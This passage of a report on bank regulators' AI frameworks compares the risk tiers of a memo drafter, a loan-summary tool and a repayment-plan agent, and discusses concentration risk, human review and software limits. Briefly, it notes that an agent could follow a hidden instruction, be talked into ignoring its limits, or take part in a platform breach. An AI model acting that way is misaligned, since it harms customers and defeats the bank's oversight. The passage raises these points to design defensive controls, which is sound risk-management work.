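However, the OCC's comparison changes both the technology and what the system may do. If a rules-based agent and a language-model agent can both change repayment plans, the second is probably riskier, because it can misunderstand a customer or follow a hidden instruction. Consequences are a good basis for deciding how closely to examine a system, but the choice of tests should also depend on the technology. Testing a rules-based agent requires checking every rule, while testing a language-model agent requires holding repeated conversations with it and trying to mislead it.

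Morrison Foerster lists factors that banks could consider: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of the system's permissions, and its links with other systems. A bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change. The framework also gives an illustrative tiering method and defines the tiers.

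Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not need to set a separate risk appetite for it. If the repayment agent changed plans without consent, for example, the bank would record compliance and operational risks to which AI had contributed. This avoids counting the same harm twice, but a board may see many small AI problems in different reports without noticing that they have the same cause.

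The OCC's framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations, and banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many probably will anyway. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance although it is not legally binding. A bank that knows which factors an examiner may consider has reason to prepare answers, but without formal expectations it is free to disagree with those factors.

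### The three uses under the OCC's factors

The table applies most of these factors to the example bank, although the OCC does not supervise it.

| Factor | Memo draft | Loan file summary | Repayment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | A manager reads a wrong figure | The bank makes a bad loan or refuses a good one | A customer gets a plan they did not agree to |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct | Hard once the bank has paid out the loan | The bank can restore the plan, but perhaps not repair the harm |
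| Autonomy | Low; the analyst edits the draft | Low if the underwriter reads the file, higher if not | High |
| Permissions | Read lending statistics | Read application files | Read accounts and change plans |
| Data sensitivity | Low | High | High |
| Provenance | Outside supplier | Outside supplier | Outside supplier |
| Explainability | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The memo clearly belongs in the lowest tier, but the order of the other two is less obvious. A bank that scored exposure alone would put the summaries first, because they affect £60 million of lending and the agent affects only £8 million of debt. Ranking by expected cost would give the same order. If the agent makes 40 wrong changes a year at £270 each, customers pay £10,800 too much, about a tenth of what the bank loses through faulty summaries.

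The agent should still rank higher because its worst case is much larger than its average. A faulty update to the summaries would affect about 24 files on the first working day, and an underwriter might notice something odd. If the agent can act on accounts without being asked, a faulty update could extend all 4,000 plans over a weekend without anyone having to approve or even see the changes, which would cost customers nearly £1.1 million in interest.

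The bank can lower that risk by changing the agent's permissions. If the agent could only propose a plan, which the customer and an employee would both have to accept, its risk would be closer to that of the summary tool. If it could change plans by itself but only to shorten them, a mistake would never make the customer pay extra interest, though the customer might not be able to afford the higher monthly payments. The bank should therefore rate the agent together with its permissions, and rate it again if anyone extends them.

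### State, British and Canadian supervisors

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for US state banking agencies published a guide in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Like the OCC's framework, the guide gives banks some idea of what to prepare for an examination.

Pape notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. These banks hold a much smaller share of the industry's assets, because several of the largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Such a bank could therefore use an agent that SR 26-2 excludes and still face detailed questions about that agent from a state examiner.

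The example bank has to follow SS1/23, which does not exclude generative AI. The Bank of England's definition of a model covers statistical methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, which describes a language model fairly well. Treating the summaries as model output seems the safer reading, because they inform lending decisions and can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict, although a firm might argue that a summary is writing, not an estimate. The agent is harder to classify because its output is partly an action, though it first has to assess what the customer wants and can afford.

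SS1/23 lets the bank apply less scrutiny to the memo by putting it in a low tier. The language model would score high on complexity in all three uses, so the bank would have to distinguish them mainly by materiality, which measures size and purpose better than it measures autonomy. The bank could add autonomy as a separate factor.

OSFI's new guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, goes further. Its definition of a model is broad enough to cover one whose output is a draft, a summary or a changed plan, and its risk-rating factors include autonomy. A Canadian bank could still exempt the memo from most requirements by rating its risk as negligible.

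### Rating each use or the shared model

A single rating for the language model would be wrong for most of its uses. If the bank put the model in tier 1 because of the repayment agent, the analyst would need a full validation to draft a memo. The bank would not examine the agent closely if it put the model in tier 3 because most employees only write memos with it. The OCC's factors support rating each use separately, because consequences, autonomy and permissions depend on the use.

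Separate ratings also help to control new uses. An approval for "summarising loan files, without recommending a decision" gives the underwriter a clear limit, whereas general approval of the language model would allow almost anything. The bank still needs to detect breaches. It could search requests for words such as "approve" or "recommend", although employees can phrase the same request in many ways.

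Rating each use of a model separately can hide a large shared dependency. Suppose a bank has 60 minor uses of the same language model, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year and a cost of £50,000 if it does. The expected loss is £60,000 a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing £300,000 or more in a year is only about 1 in 800. If they all come from the shared model, the expected loss is the same, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that all 60 uses fail together and the bank loses £3 million. The separate ratings would be identical in both cases, because each use still has a 2% chance of losing £50,000.

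A supplier's update could cause such a failure. If a new version handled negative numbers badly, it might report debts as savings in the memo, the summaries and the agent's conversations all at once. The supplier could also withdraw the model or suffer an outage. If summaries save underwriters half an hour per file, an outage of five working days affecting 120 files would add 60 hours of reading. The delay would be longer if newer underwriters had never learned to work from full files.

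The risk extends beyond one bank, since many banks may use the same supplier. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that advances in AI may require closer attention to banks' dependence on outside technology providers. Their sources also say that American regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

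The OCC's framework only partly addresses this. Its factors include links between systems, and Morrison Foerster notes that internal reports may cover concentrations. But the OCC says the framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". Under SR 26-2, banks should consider risk in aggregate, but the guidance excludes language models. A national bank could therefore follow both documents without ever assessing the combined effects of a failure of its main language model.

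The bank can rate each use separately and still record that they all depend on the same model. It could create one inventory entry for the supplier's model, listing the current version, known faults and a fallback, and link every use to it. The assessor would then estimate the combined harm if all the linked uses failed at once. If that harm exceeds the threshold for a higher tier, the bank would test the shared model more thoroughly, even if no single use justified it. The bank could repeat the same few hundred tests whenever the supplier changes the version and apply the results to all 60 uses.

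Adding a second supplier is a more expensive safeguard and may protect the bank less than it expects. Suppose two language models each summarise 5% of test files incorrectly. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about 2.5 files out of 1,000. If both fail on 20, they share many weaknesses, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. The second model would still help if the first had an outage, but would be a poor check on its accuracy.

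### Human review as a control

The most common safeguard is to have a person check the output. The OCC's framework distinguishes two forms. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or it takes effect, as the analyst who edits the memo does. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who watches the agent's conversations on a screen meets this definition only if they can stop a change in time.

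Some regulators doubt that human review of individual outputs is reliable. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

There are good reasons to doubt that human approval will catch a model's errors. An underwriter who reads a summary cannot see what it leaves out and would have to open the file to find omissions. But reading every file would remove most of the time saved, which was the reason for using the model. It is also hard to stay alert for rare errors. If an employee approves 80 of an agent's proposals a day and 1% are wrong, most days contain one error or none. The bank might also reward employees for speed.

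A defender of human review could answer that these faults lie in how banks organise it. Reviewers do better when they see the original evidence, have enough time and can reject a proposal without having to justify the delay. Making an executive accountable gives them a reason to pay for good controls, but it does not replace reviewers, because the executive will learn of a wrong repayment plan only after the customer has received it.

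The bank can measure how well its own reviewers work without settling this argument in general. Over a month, it could hold all the agent's changes for approval and mix in 50 deliberately wrong proposals, with software that stops those 50 from taking effect even if approved. If reviewers catch 30, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. At that rate, they would miss about 16 of 40 real errors a year, and plausibly anywhere from 11 to 21. The assessor can use that figure to estimate residual risk.

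Validators could test the summaries the same way, by removing an important debt from 50 of them and counting how often underwriters notice. If underwriters notice in only 10 cases, they are relying on the model much more than the bank's description of the process suggests, and the summary tool may need a higher risk tier.

Software limits can contain an agent's errors when people fail to notice them. The bank could prevent the agent from extending any loan by more than six months, or from changing more than 50 plans a day. A fault that began on Friday morning and was found on Monday morning would then affect at most 150 customers instead of 4,000. The limits have to be in the account system and not just in the agent's written instructions, because the agent may misread those or a customer may persuade it to ignore them. Anand and colleagues mention that agents developed by OpenAI were involved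 in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which is a reason not to rely on an agent to stay within its limits.

It seems sensible to combine these controls for the repayment agent. Small changes within fixed limits could take effect at once, with a clear notice and a two-week period in which the customer can cancel. Anything larger would wait for an employee who can see the account and the full conversation. That employee would have far fewer cases to read and more time for each.
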